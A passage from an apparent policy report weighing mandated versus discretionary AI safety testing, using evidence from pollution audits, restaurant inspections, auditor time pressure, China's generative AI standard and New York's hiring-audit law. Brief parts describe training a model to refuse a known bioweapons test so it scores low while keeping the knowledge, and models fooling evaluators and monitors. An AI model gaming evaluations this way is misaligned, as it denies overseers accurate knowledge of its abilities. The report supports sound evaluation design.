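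Discretion also left large gaps. The model implies that half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In AI testing terms, the Board traded coverage for depth. A separate simulation in the supplement suggests that this can be sensible when a regulator has little information. When the simulated regulator could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution, it did best by concentrating on the few plants that looked dirtiest. When it could observe 60%, it did better by spreading its inspections more widely.

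Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce pollution further. Some of them later helped set up a market in pollution permits in Surat, Gujarat, with devices that measure factories' emissions continuously. Pande and Ryan (2023), in *Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, report that plants in the market emitted 20–30% less particulate matter than a control group. The scheme also capped emissions and made plants pay for exceeding their allowances, so the reduction can't be attributed to monitoring alone.

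### When the plant chooses its auditor

The same team ran another experiment in Gujarat, on private auditors. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor had to visit in three different seasons and measure pollution each time, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. These written requirements were strict, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

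Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this duty produced a lot of paperwork but little reliable testing. Auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as $200–300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them. In the control group, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, many of them just below it. The Board considered the audits so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

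The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a few weeks.
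- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these repeat checks.

Auditors became 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some of them worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the treated plants, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people. The treated plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

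The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. Random assignment may have done little without the repeat checks, for example, because an auditor who did not fear being caught could still save money by inventing the readings.

Random assignment had opposite effects in the two experiments because it replaced different people's choices. In the inspection experiment it replaced those of a regulator that knew something about where the worst pollution was, and in the audit experiment those of a plant that wanted a favourable report. Freedom to choose seems to help when the person choosing wants to find problems and has some idea where they are. TÜV Rheinland, which PIP chose and paid, had much less reason to look hard for problems.

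Two other studies that Pande and Ryan discuss show how regulated parties can exploit this freedom. Oliva (2015) examined compulsory emissions tests for cars in Mexico City. Supposedly different cars had suspiciously similar results, which suggested that test centres were measuring a clean "donor" car and using its results to pass a dirty one. Oliva estimated that about 10% of tests on cars at least ten years old were fraudulent. The AI equivalent would be to give evaluators a safer model than the one customers use.

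Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011) studied US petrol rules that let refiners decide which ozone-forming compounds to remove. Refiners removed the compounds that were cheapest to remove, not the most harmful ones, and air quality did not improve. California's rules, which named particular compounds, did improve air quality. This is a good argument for naming severe risks in a rule if the developer would otherwise choose which ones to test, but a weaker argument for limiting an independent evaluator, who has no similar reason to pick the cheapest option.

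### Many detailed rules or a few broad standards

The Gujarat studies are about where inspectors go. John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995) compared American and Australian nursing homes to study what inspectors look for when they arrive. American inspectors at the time had to check more than 500 detailed federal rules, while Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards on matters such as residents' privacy and whether a nursing home felt homelike.

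The Braithwaites found that Australian inspectors, who used 31 broad standards, agreed with each other more reliably than American inspectors, who had 500 rules. This was true even though the broad standards relied on terms like "homelike", whose meaning people dispute. The Braithwaites attributed the difference to the number of rules. No inspector could keep 500 in mind, so each concentrated on a familiar selection, and inspectors with different selections would report different problems in the same home. Although every rule was mandatory, the length of the list gave American inspectors a great deal of discretion. Australian teams could consider and discuss all 31 of their standards.

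A list of 500 required AI tests might have a similar effect on human evaluators, who would have to decide which results to examine closely. But software can run a long list of automated tests without skipping any, so the problem would arise mostly when people interpret results or carry out tests that need human effort.

The comparison was not an experiment, and the two countries' inspection systems differed in other ways, including how inspectors dealt with staff and residents. Consistency is also a limited measure of quality, because two inspectors can agree while both overlooking a resident's bedsores. The study is good evidence that more detailed rules don't always make inspections more uniform, but it doesn't establish that Australian inspectors found more of the serious problems.

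### Human judgement and algorithms

A rule can also require inspectors to follow a formula that ranks targets by risk, instead of letting them choose or assigning targets at random. The evidence on whether formulas do better is mixed, and their performance seems to depend on the quality of the data.

In Senegal, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues ran a field experiment in which tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. The algorithm's audits detected 89% less tax evasion than the inspectors' did. Inspectors were also less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, so part of the gap may reflect a lack of enthusiasm for cases they hadn't chosen. The researchers estimated that even a more sophisticated algorithm would have increased the evasion detected only moderately because the data were so limited.

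*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* reaches a more favourable conclusion about algorithms. It uses machine learning to predict where inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration would prevent the most injuries. It estimates that the agency could have averted 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspected without spending more, a benefit worth about $1.2 billion. This estimate is a projection from past data, whereas the Senegalese experiment observed real audits.

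An algorithm needs many past inspections with known outcomes, and AI evaluators have tested only a small number of frontier models, each different from the last. A formula for choosing tests would probably resemble the simple Senegalese one more than the American one. It could still help by drawing evaluators' attention to risks, especially if they had to explain why they ignored one it ranked highly.

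### What carries over to AI testing

A regulator's choice of which model to test, such as the AI Office's choice under Article 92, most closely resembles the Gujarat inspections. But the Gujarat Board oversees thousands of plants, while the AI Office oversees a few dozen providers, only some of which have the most capable models. With enough staff, the AI Office could test every frontier model, so choosing between them would matter less.

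An external evaluator who already has a model to test must choose which risks to examine and which methods to use. The Gujarat experiment treats every inspection as roughly the same short visit, so it doesn't directly show whether an evaluator who may follow up a strange answer about deception will find more than one who must finish a set list. However, when the Board carried out many more of the inspections it was supposed to make, it found plenty of minor violations but no more of the worst ones. If a rule requires a minimum amount of testing, the extra tests could similarly produce many small findings and miss a rare, dangerous ability.

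AI evaluators also know much less about where faults are likely to be. The Board had dealt with the same plants for years and knew which industries were dirty. An evaluator may get a few weeks with a new model whose weaknesses differ from its predecessor's. Incidents and earlier tests provide some clues, but if these are poor, the evaluator's choices may be little better than random. Expecting a threefold advantage would then be far too optimistic.

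The consequences of leaving something unchecked also differ. In the model, the Board aims to reduce total pollution, so it can reasonably neglect hundreds of plants that are probably only a little over the limit. Leaving half of a frontier model's severe risks untested is harder to justify, because a single one could cause enormous harm. Even if evaluators were as good at targeting as the Board, the case for requiring some testing of every severe risk would be stronger.

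The auditor experiment applies more directly to AI, since developers usually choose their own external evaluators and could favour undemanding ones. A regulator could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund and have another team repeat some of their tests. However, few organisations can test frontier models well, which limits what random assignment could achieve. Repeat tests would also be harder to interpret than repeat readings from a chimney, because two honest evaluators can get very different results from the same model if one is better at elicitation. Paying evaluators for matching results could therefore discourage the more skilful one from reporting an ability the other missed.

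## What do evaluators drop when time runs short?

In the Gujarat experiments, every inspection counts as roughly the same amount of work. But an inspector who is tired or running late can do less during a visit and still file a complete report. Restaurant inspections are well suited to measuring this, because inspectors usually work alone, make several visits a day and record when each visit begins and ends.

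### Restaurant inspectors late in the day

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County (Illinois) and Camden County (New Jersey). Each additional inspection in an inspector's day led to 3.15% fewer citations for violations. When a visit could run past the inspector's usual finishing time, citations fell by 5.07%.

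To get these figures, they compared the same inspector's visits to the same business, so differences between strict and lenient inspectors, or between clean and dirty kitchens, can't explain the result. They also adjusted for factors such as the time of day and the type of inspection. They counted a visit as a likely overrun if it would end after the inspector's usual finishing time, assuming it took as long as the business's previous inspection.

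Cleaner kitchens probably don't explain why inspectors cited fewer violations late in the day. Inspectors had little say over their schedules, and businesses whose next inspection was likely to overrun had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous one, compared with 2.3 for the others. Ibanez and Toffel also assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but don't invent them, since each citation requires evidence. On that assumption, fewer citations late in the day mean more missed violations.

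The effects are modest. The average inspection found 2.4 violations, so a 5% drop means that inspectors miss about one violation for every eight inspections likely to run over time. An inspector would cite about 9% fewer violations on the fourth visit of the day than on the first.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), measures fatigue in hours instead of visits. Its online supplement reports 3.73% fewer citations for each hour the inspector had already spent inspecting that day, and 5.0% fewer when the visit was likely to run over. The drop was about 10% when the visit was likely to run over by more than an hour and a half. The overrun result is less certain than the fatigue result because, in the working paper, it was no longer statistically significant once Ibanez and Toffel adjusted for the exact hour of the day.

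The supplement also reports that likely overruns reduced citations for noncritical violations by 6.29% but had no statistically significant effect on citations for critical ones. Critical violations, such as unsafe food preparation, contribute more directly to illness, and inspection forms or records in all three places distinguished them from other violations. Hurried inspectors may have protected the most important checks, but the estimate for critical violations is too imprecise to rule out a similar drop.

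Lateness and tiredness seem to affect inspectors differently. When an inspection was likely to run late, inspectors finished about 4% sooner but cited violations at about the same rate, so they probably just did less. As they worked more hours in a day, they shortened their visits and found fewer violations per hour. Tired inspectors also cited fewer of both critical and noncritical violations, although the evidence is weaker for critical ones.

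After seeing a business that had clearly got worse since its last inspection, inspectors also cited about 8% more violations at the next, unrelated business. The rules were the same, so inspectors could evidently find more violations than they usually did.

AI evaluators who read long records of a model's behaviour could tire in a similar way, and a developer's release date might affect them much as the end of a shift affects a restaurant inspector. The daily effect may be smaller for evaluators, at least until the last few days before release, because they can usually finish a record the next morning, while an inspector who stops halfway has to travel back.

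### Auditors with too few hours

Financial auditors have a time budget for each client, which makes them a closer match for AI evaluators on a fixed contract. Their best-known shortcut is premature sign-off, in which an auditor records a required step as complete without doing it. Rhode found in 1978 that most US public accountants had done this at least once. Requiring a step therefore didn't guarantee that auditors did it, and the audit file would have looked the same either way.

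*Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), which used data from practising auditors, reports that this kind of behaviour became much more common as budgets neared what auditors considered unattainable. A slightly tight budget may do little harm and may even help. Experiments by Glover and Choo suggest that moderate time pressure leads auditors to ignore irrelevant information, while severe pressure leads them to ignore relevant information as well.

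Auditors are more likely to sign off a step prematurely if they consider it unimportant, according to research reviewed in *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, by Nehme, Michael and Haslam. One study the paper cites found that premature sign-off increased as time budgets tightened but fell when they became extremely tight. Perhaps auditors stop trying to meet a budget that is obviously impossible and ask for more time instead.

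*The Effect of Risk Misstatement* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2004) describes an experiment in which auditors under time pressure considered two other shortcuts, testing only part of a selected sample and accepting doubtful evidence. Auditors were less inclined to cut the sample when the risk of a misstatement in the accounts was high, but the level of risk made no clear difference to their willingness to accept doubtful evidence. The second result is worrying because a reviewer can detect a thin sample by counting the items, but may not be able to tell that an auditor accepted a weak explanation.

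Both shortcuts have equivalents in AI testing. An evaluator could run a deception test 20 times instead of 100, or accept the developer's explanation that a strange answer came from a software fault without checking it. A rule that specifies the number of runs would prevent the small sample but would not require the evaluator to check the explanation.

Auditors also hide the shortage of time. Nehme and colleagues surveyed 145 auditors at the Big Four firms in the UK. The respondents generally thought they shouldn't under-report their hours, but many knowingly did so when a budget was tight. They recorded chargeable time as non-chargeable and worked in their personal time. This may help the current audit, since the work gets done, but the old budget will look sufficient to whoever sets next year's.

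These studies rely on auditors' accounts of what they have done or would do in a hypothetical case, so they are better evidence of which shortcuts tempt auditors than of how often auditors take them. Audit firms also compete on fees, and auditors want good evaluations from their managers. A nonprofit that tests AI models may face less of this pressure, although it still has to finish before the developer's deadline if it wants to influence the release.

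### What fraud checklists do to judgement

Audit research on fraud also tests whether a list helps or hinders people who still have time to think. A "red flag" questionnaire lists warning signs of fraud, such as managers who put heavy pressure on staff to meet budgets. Pincus (1989) asked auditors to assess the risk of fraud, some with the questionnaire and some without. Hayes (2006) explains in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* that auditors with the questionnaire gathered warning signs more fully and more consistently.

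However, when the case involved an actual fraud, the auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it, even though their information was more complete. In AI testing terms, the questionnaire improved coverage but made the final judgement worse.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found a similar problem with 69 auditors. They used a real fraud case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action, and varied two kinds of help:

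- **A standard risk checklist:** auditors who had it rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't.
- **A standard audit programme:** auditors who had this ready-made list of procedures designed weaker tests for fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

The standard programme is the more relevant of the two to rules that name tests. It gave auditors a reasonable set of starting procedures, but they apparently adapted it too little to the particular company. An AI evaluator with a standard deception test might similarly run it on a model whose odd behaviour called for something else. But 69 auditors is a small sample for an experiment that varied two things at once, and planning an audit on paper is different from carrying one out.

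One possible reason for the low risk ratings is that long lists contain many items that don't apply. Hayes describes an experiment by Hackenbrack in which irrelevant information made auditors' assessments of fraud risk less extreme. A few serious warning signs could similarly be hard to notice among 30 reassuring answers. Such lists also tend to grow. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness*, notes that one US auditing standard listed 25 red flags and its successor listed 42. In an earlier study that Moyes cites, audit partners considered only a third of the red flags significant predictors of fraud.

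Experiments like these mostly tested generic checklists, and a list that fits the client might do better. *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* (Boritz and Timoshenko, 2014) notes that people often interpret the experiments as evidence that checklists produce worse results than unaided judgement, which goes too far. Eining and colleagues (1997) found that auditors who relied on a decision aid got better at distinguishing between levels of fraud risk. There is also a good argument for giving auditors some kind of list, because fraud is so rare that most of them have little chance to learn from experience. The same is true of AI evaluators and catastrophic abilities.

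Hayes also describes an experiment that more directly tests the effect of a new duty. In the late 1990s, a US standard began to require auditors to assess fraud risk separately from the overall risk of the audit. Zimbelman (1997) found that auditors under this requirement spent longer reading the warning signs and budgeted more hours for the audit, but they added hours whether or not the case involved fraud. The duty increased effort, which favours "shall", but did not direct that effort to the case that needed it. These auditors could also plan for extra hours, whereas an evaluator with a fixed budget has to take them from other work.

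### Why effort moves to what someone checks

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) developed a model that helps explain which tasks lose time. A worker has several tasks, but the employer can measure performance on only some of them. If the employer rewards the measurable tasks, the worker shifts effort to them from the others. One of their examples is teachers, who may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

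A simplified version has two tasks. An evaluator spends *t*<sub>1</sub> hours on the tests a rule names and *t*<sub>2</sub> hours on open-ended testing. Each hour brings a reward, *β*<sub>1</sub> for named tests and *β*<sub>2</sub> for open-ended work, and *C* is the cost of the total time. The evaluator chooses hours to maximise:

*β*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> − *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>)

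An hour takes the same effort on either task, so the evaluator gives every hour to the task with the higher reward and splits time between them only if the rewards are equal. A regulator can easily check whether the evaluator ran a named test and penalise an omission, which makes *β*<sub>1</sub> positive. It can't easily tell whether three days of open-ended testing were careful or lazy, so *β*<sub>2</sub> may be close to zero. In that case, even a small penalty for missing a named test would move all of the evaluator's time to the named tests.

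An employer may do better with no performance reward. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without one, because they would rather be moderately busy than idle. On a flat wage, they are willing to divide that work as the employer asks. If the measurable and unmeasurable tasks are both essential, this can be better than a strong incentive that leads people to neglect one of them. An employer can also give the two tasks to different people, so that no one has to split their time between them.

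The all-or-nothing result comes from treating the two tasks as perfect substitutes. Real people get bored, take pride in their work and want a good reputation. The restaurant inspectors cited only 5% fewer violations when they were running late. An evaluator whose reputation depends on finding what others miss has a high *β*<sub>2</sub> however the rule is worded, while one who needs repeat business from the developer may have a negative *β*<sub>2</sub>.

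In the model, people who run short of time keep doing the work that someone checks, whereas the restaurant inspectors and auditors seem to have kept doing the work they considered important. In restaurant inspections the two largely overlap, because the form marks the critical items. They may differ in AI testing, because open-ended testing could be the most valuable part of an evaluation and also the part whose absence is hardest to notice.

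### A worked time budget

The effect of a list of required tests depends heavily on how many hours the evaluator has left after finishing it. In an example with invented figures, an evaluator has 160 hours and a rule requires 12 tests that take 10 hours each, which leaves 40 hours free. The model has a serious fault that the list doesn't cover. The evaluator finds it at a constant rate of 0.01 per hour of free investigation, so the chance of finding it in *h* free hours is 1 − e<sup>−0.01*h*</sup>.

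| Total hours | Required tests | Free hours | Chance of finding the unlisted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | None | 160 | 80% |
| 160 | 12, at 10 hours each | 40 | 33% |
| 160 | 16, at 10 hours each | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 8 at 10 hours each, with 4 dropped | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 12, at 6 hours 40 minutes each | 0 | 0% |

The list reduces the chance of finding the unlisted fault from 80% to 33%. But the evaluator with 160 free hours might not test for some of the listed risks, and the table doesn't count faults that the 12 tests would have caught.

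The last two rows show what could happen if the developer halves the evaluator's time. Dropping four tests would break the rule, and anyone could tell by counting. Shortening every test by a third might not break it, because the evaluator would still have run all 12. If the rule specifies only which tests to run, shortening them is safer for the evaluator, and the lost depth may never appear in a report. Under a permissive clause, the evaluator could run the four most important tests in full and keep 40 hours free, but could also skip most of the testing without breaking any rule.

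The same figures give a rough way to judge whether to require another test. A thirteenth test would reduce the free time from 40 hours to 30, and the chance of finding the unlisted fault from 33% to 26%. If the faults are equally serious, the new test is worth adding only if it has more than about a 7% chance of finding a fault. An evaluator with 160 free hours who gave up 10 of them would reduce the chance of finding the unlisted fault by only about 2 percentage points, so each added test lowers that chance by more as the list gets longer.

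All of this depends on a guessed discovery rate. At 0.001 an hour, 160 free hours would give only a 15% chance of success, and the evaluator would probably do better to spend most of the time on a good list. The rate is also unlikely to be constant. An evaluator may need a week to learn how a new model behaves before investigation becomes productive, in which case 40 free hours could be worth much less than a quarter of 160.

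### How much time AI evaluators get

METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a hurry. It published preliminary results for o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released both models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores.

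METR therefore ran its tests but cut back on elicitation, much as the evaluator in the last row of the table thins all 12 tests. A count of the tests would not show this. Unlike an evaluator who signs off prematurely, METR disclosed the cutback publicly, so readers could treat its scores as a lower limit on what o3 could do.

Other evaluators also had little time. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week, after allowing several months for earlier models. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. METR also said that testing a model's capabilities before release isn't enough by itself to manage the risks. More time would help evaluators elicit those capabilities more thoroughly, but it wouldn't show how people use the model after release.

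The Code of Practice now gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time. For one person working eight hours a day, that is 160 hours, the same as in the illustration. A team of five would have 800 hours, with 680 left after the same 12 tests. Readers can therefore infer little about the depth of testing from the 20 days unless the company also reports how many people worked on the tests.

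Evaluators also lose time to preparation, such as connecting the model to their tools and fixing the mundane faults that El Filali and Bedar describe. If this takes ten of the 20 days, it leaves ten for testing, which effectively puts the evaluator in the lower half of the table. A developer could save evaluators much of that time with little effort by giving them an early version of the model to practise on.

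Embedded assessments, like those OpenAI announced in November 2026, could give evaluators even more time, because evaluators inside a company can start before a model is finished and continue after its release. But evaluators have no standard way of reporting their hours and staff, so it's hard to say whether external testing in 2026 is generally less rushed than it was for o3. Two reports might both describe "three weeks of testing" when one involved a single researcher and the other a team of ten. Staff hours are also scarce at public authorities such as the AI Office, whose evaluation unit is small.

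### Has automation eased the limit?

Software can run a fixed set of tests overnight without skipping any because of fatigue or lack of time. If automation cut each of the 12 tests in the illustration from 10 hours of an evaluator's time to 2, the list would take 24 hours and leave 136 free. The chance of finding the unlisted fault would rise from 33% to 74%, with no change in the rule.

That gain disappears if the regulator adds enough tests to use up the time saved. A regulator that noticed how quick the tests had become might require 60 of them, which would again take 120 hours. This could still be worthwhile, since 60 tests cover more risks than 12, but the evaluator would have no more time to investigate than before.

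Automation saves much less time on work that requires judgement. An evaluator still has to decide whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation, and whether a false statement was deception or a mistake. As AI agents take on longer tasks, each test also produces a longer record to read. Suppose an automated system flags 300 suspicious records and a person needs 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours, so an evaluator with 40 free hours would get through 120. If evaluators tire as restaurant inspectors do, they might also check records less carefully late in a long day.

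AI can also do some of the open-ended searching. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks, which met the company's goal in October, is encouraging because it looks for new ways to defeat safeguards rather than running a fixed test. But checking whether a jailbreak worked is relatively easy. Finding deception is harder to automate because the system needs a reliable way to recognise it, and a model that fools human evaluators may also fool an automated one.

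Developers also influence who benefits from the time saved. If the required tests take only 24 hours, a company under competitive pressure might decide that evaluators need five days instead of 20. The evaluator in the illustration would then have 40 hours, with 16 left after the required tests. The chance of finding the unlisted fault would be about 15%, less than half the chance before automation.

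## What do fixed lists of tests measure, and what do they miss?

The worked example in the previous section counted the hours a list of required tests takes, but assumed the tests were good at finding the faults they covered. China's safety standard for generative AI and New York City's law on hiring software both name their tests, so we can check how much those tests reveal. These rules mostly concern everyday harms such as discrimination, so they are better evidence of how lists work than of how to test for catastrophic abilities.

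### China's question banks

In China, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have to assess the services' safety. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets the standard for this assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups:

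- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that builds on this document, took effect in November 2025 with the same list and main figures.

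| What the company tests | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | The model refuses at most 5% |
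| Training data, checked by hand | Not applicable | 4,000 items | 96% of items are acceptable |

The third row is a sensible safeguard. Without it, a company could pass the second test with a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive.

The list guarantees that the question bank covers each risk, but the 90% pass mark applies to all the answers together, so a model can pass without being safe on every risk. A company needs only 20 questions on a risk such as invasion of privacy. In a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. If its other answers were acceptable, a model that gave an unacceptable answer to all ten would still score 99%, and one that failed completely on nine such risks would pass with about 91%.

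Both documents mix mandatory and weaker wording. In the 2024 version, the question bank "shall" be comprehensive but "should" contain 2,000 questions, and failing to meet a "should" cannot change the overall result. In the 2025 standard, the 90% pass mark is a "shall", but the test methods are in an annex "for reference", and the standard itself is recommended rather than compulsory. A company seeking approval for its service may follow the annex anyway, because the test methods show what assessors are likely to expect.

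The standard includes no tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2024, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and about its possible use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard drops the passage. A company might include a question about making a bomb under terrorism, but that would check only whether the model refuses a plain request, not whether it could answer correctly or whether a determined user could get it to do so. Other Chinese guidance discusses loss of control and weapons, so the omission doesn't mean regulators are unaware of these dangers.

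### New York's impact ratio

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.3 would comply with it by publishing the result, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

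Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 50 applicants in this example didn't state their sex. The published ratio would still be 0.8. But if all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and their actual impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 advanced instead, it would be 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the 116 audits they could find, 83% of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic, as they acknowledge, because it assigns every unknown applicant to a single group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

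Some auditors also tested very little. The law lets them use artificial test data if an employer has too little real data, and some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator. Such audits contain the required statistic but reveal nothing about the tool. This is possible partly because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

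Nearly every audit covered only the categories that the law required. The law's list omits age and disability, both well-known grounds for discrimination in hiring. Employers had little reason to pay for extra tests whose results they might have to explain.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Few employers appear to have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job applicants from 13.

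This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets this test, and two employers could use the same software and have different duties. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. A rule that developers "shall" test any model they consider dangerous would create the same uncertainty.

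The city did little to resolve it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

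The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The failure was therefore mainly one of enforcement. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Because the law's requirements were precise, the Comptroller's staff could check each published audit against them and find what was missing. If the law had required only "appropriate" bias testing, the staff would have had more trouble showing that the department had overlooked anything.

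### Which risks do common benchmarks cover?

A drafter who wants to name tests for frontier models will probably look first at established benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well six of them cover the dangers listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total and included MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

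The researchers used an AI model to label each question with the abilities and tendencies that the Code tells companies to consider. They had first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

More than 100,000 questions were about a model's tendency to state falsehoods. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Only 31 were about cyberattacks, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 about autonomy.

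Prandi and colleagues linked 88% of the questions to harmful manipulation and only 0.4% to loss of control, two of the Code's four specified risks. The first figure is so high mainly because they treated false statements as a component of manipulation and counted ordinary factual questions as tests for false statements. Only 642 questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

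The zeros are also limited evidence about AI testing as a whole. The study left out benchmarks for coding and mathematics, as well as the specialised and often confidential tests that evaluators such as METR run. Public tests of hazardous knowledge and of AI research ability existed by 2025, but they were not among the six. The study is good evidence that a company couldn't meet the Code's requirements in mid-2025 by running the best-known benchmarks, but not that nobody was testing for loss of control.

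A mandatory list drawn from well-established tests would tend to favor what is easy to measure. Tests for bias and factual accuracy were plentiful because researchers had worked on these problems for years and could mark the answers easily. A regulator that chose well-established tests would have had tens of thousands of questions on bias, but might have had to commission new tests of whether models evade oversight.

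### When models outgrow a test

A test saturates when most models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU is a typical case. Guessing would get 25% of its questions right. GPT-3 got 44% right in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86% in 2023. Researchers later estimated that more than 6% of the questions contained errors, so the last few points may measure agreement with mistakes in the answer key.

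Saturation isn't always a problem for a legal minimum. If every chatbot in China scored 98% on a test with a 90% pass mark, the regulator might be satisfied. The test would no longer show which chatbot was safest, but it could still catch an unusually bad one.

The problem is more serious when a low score is supposed to show that a model is not dangerous. Suppose a rule says that a model needs no special safeguards if it solves fewer than half of 40 hacking tasks. The test is useful while models solve five or ten. Once a model solves all 40, the evaluator knows it has passed the threshold but not by how much. It might be only slightly better than the tasks require, or it might be able to break into a bank's computers. The evaluator needs harder tasks to find out, but the rule doesn't require them.

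Rules also change more slowly than models. The main figures in China's standard stayed the same between February 2024 and November 2025, while AI models became far more capable. The standard partly addresses this by calling for companies to update their questions at least once a month, but new questions about the same 31 risks won't reveal an unforeseen kind of danger that isn't on the list.

### Training for the test

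Once developers know what a test contains, they can train a model to do well on it. China's 2025 standard even suggests this. One of its example safety measures is to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again.

Training a chatbot on a bank of questions about discrimination is a reasonable way to make it safer, since the purpose is to get better answers to such questions. But if the company also uses those questions to measure the improvement, a higher score could mean that the model has learned to avoid discrimination, or only that it has learned acceptable answers to those questions. To tell the difference, the company would need to test the model on questions kept out of training.

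Benchmark questions circulate online, and developers may accidentally collect them along with other training data. Prandi and colleagues cite research that found signs of memorisation in many leading models.

A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether models had memorised GSM8K, a popular arithmetic benchmark. They wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match its style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. But the most advanced models showed little sign of this, so a leaked benchmark doesn't necessarily make a good model's score worthless.

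For dangerous abilities, the incentive is reversed. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards would prefer its model to score badly on a known test of bioweapons knowledge. It could train the model to refuse questions in that format, which would lower the score without removing the knowledge. An evaluator could detect this by rewording the questions or fine-tuning the model, but a rule that named only the original test wouldn't require either.

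### When the model recognises the test

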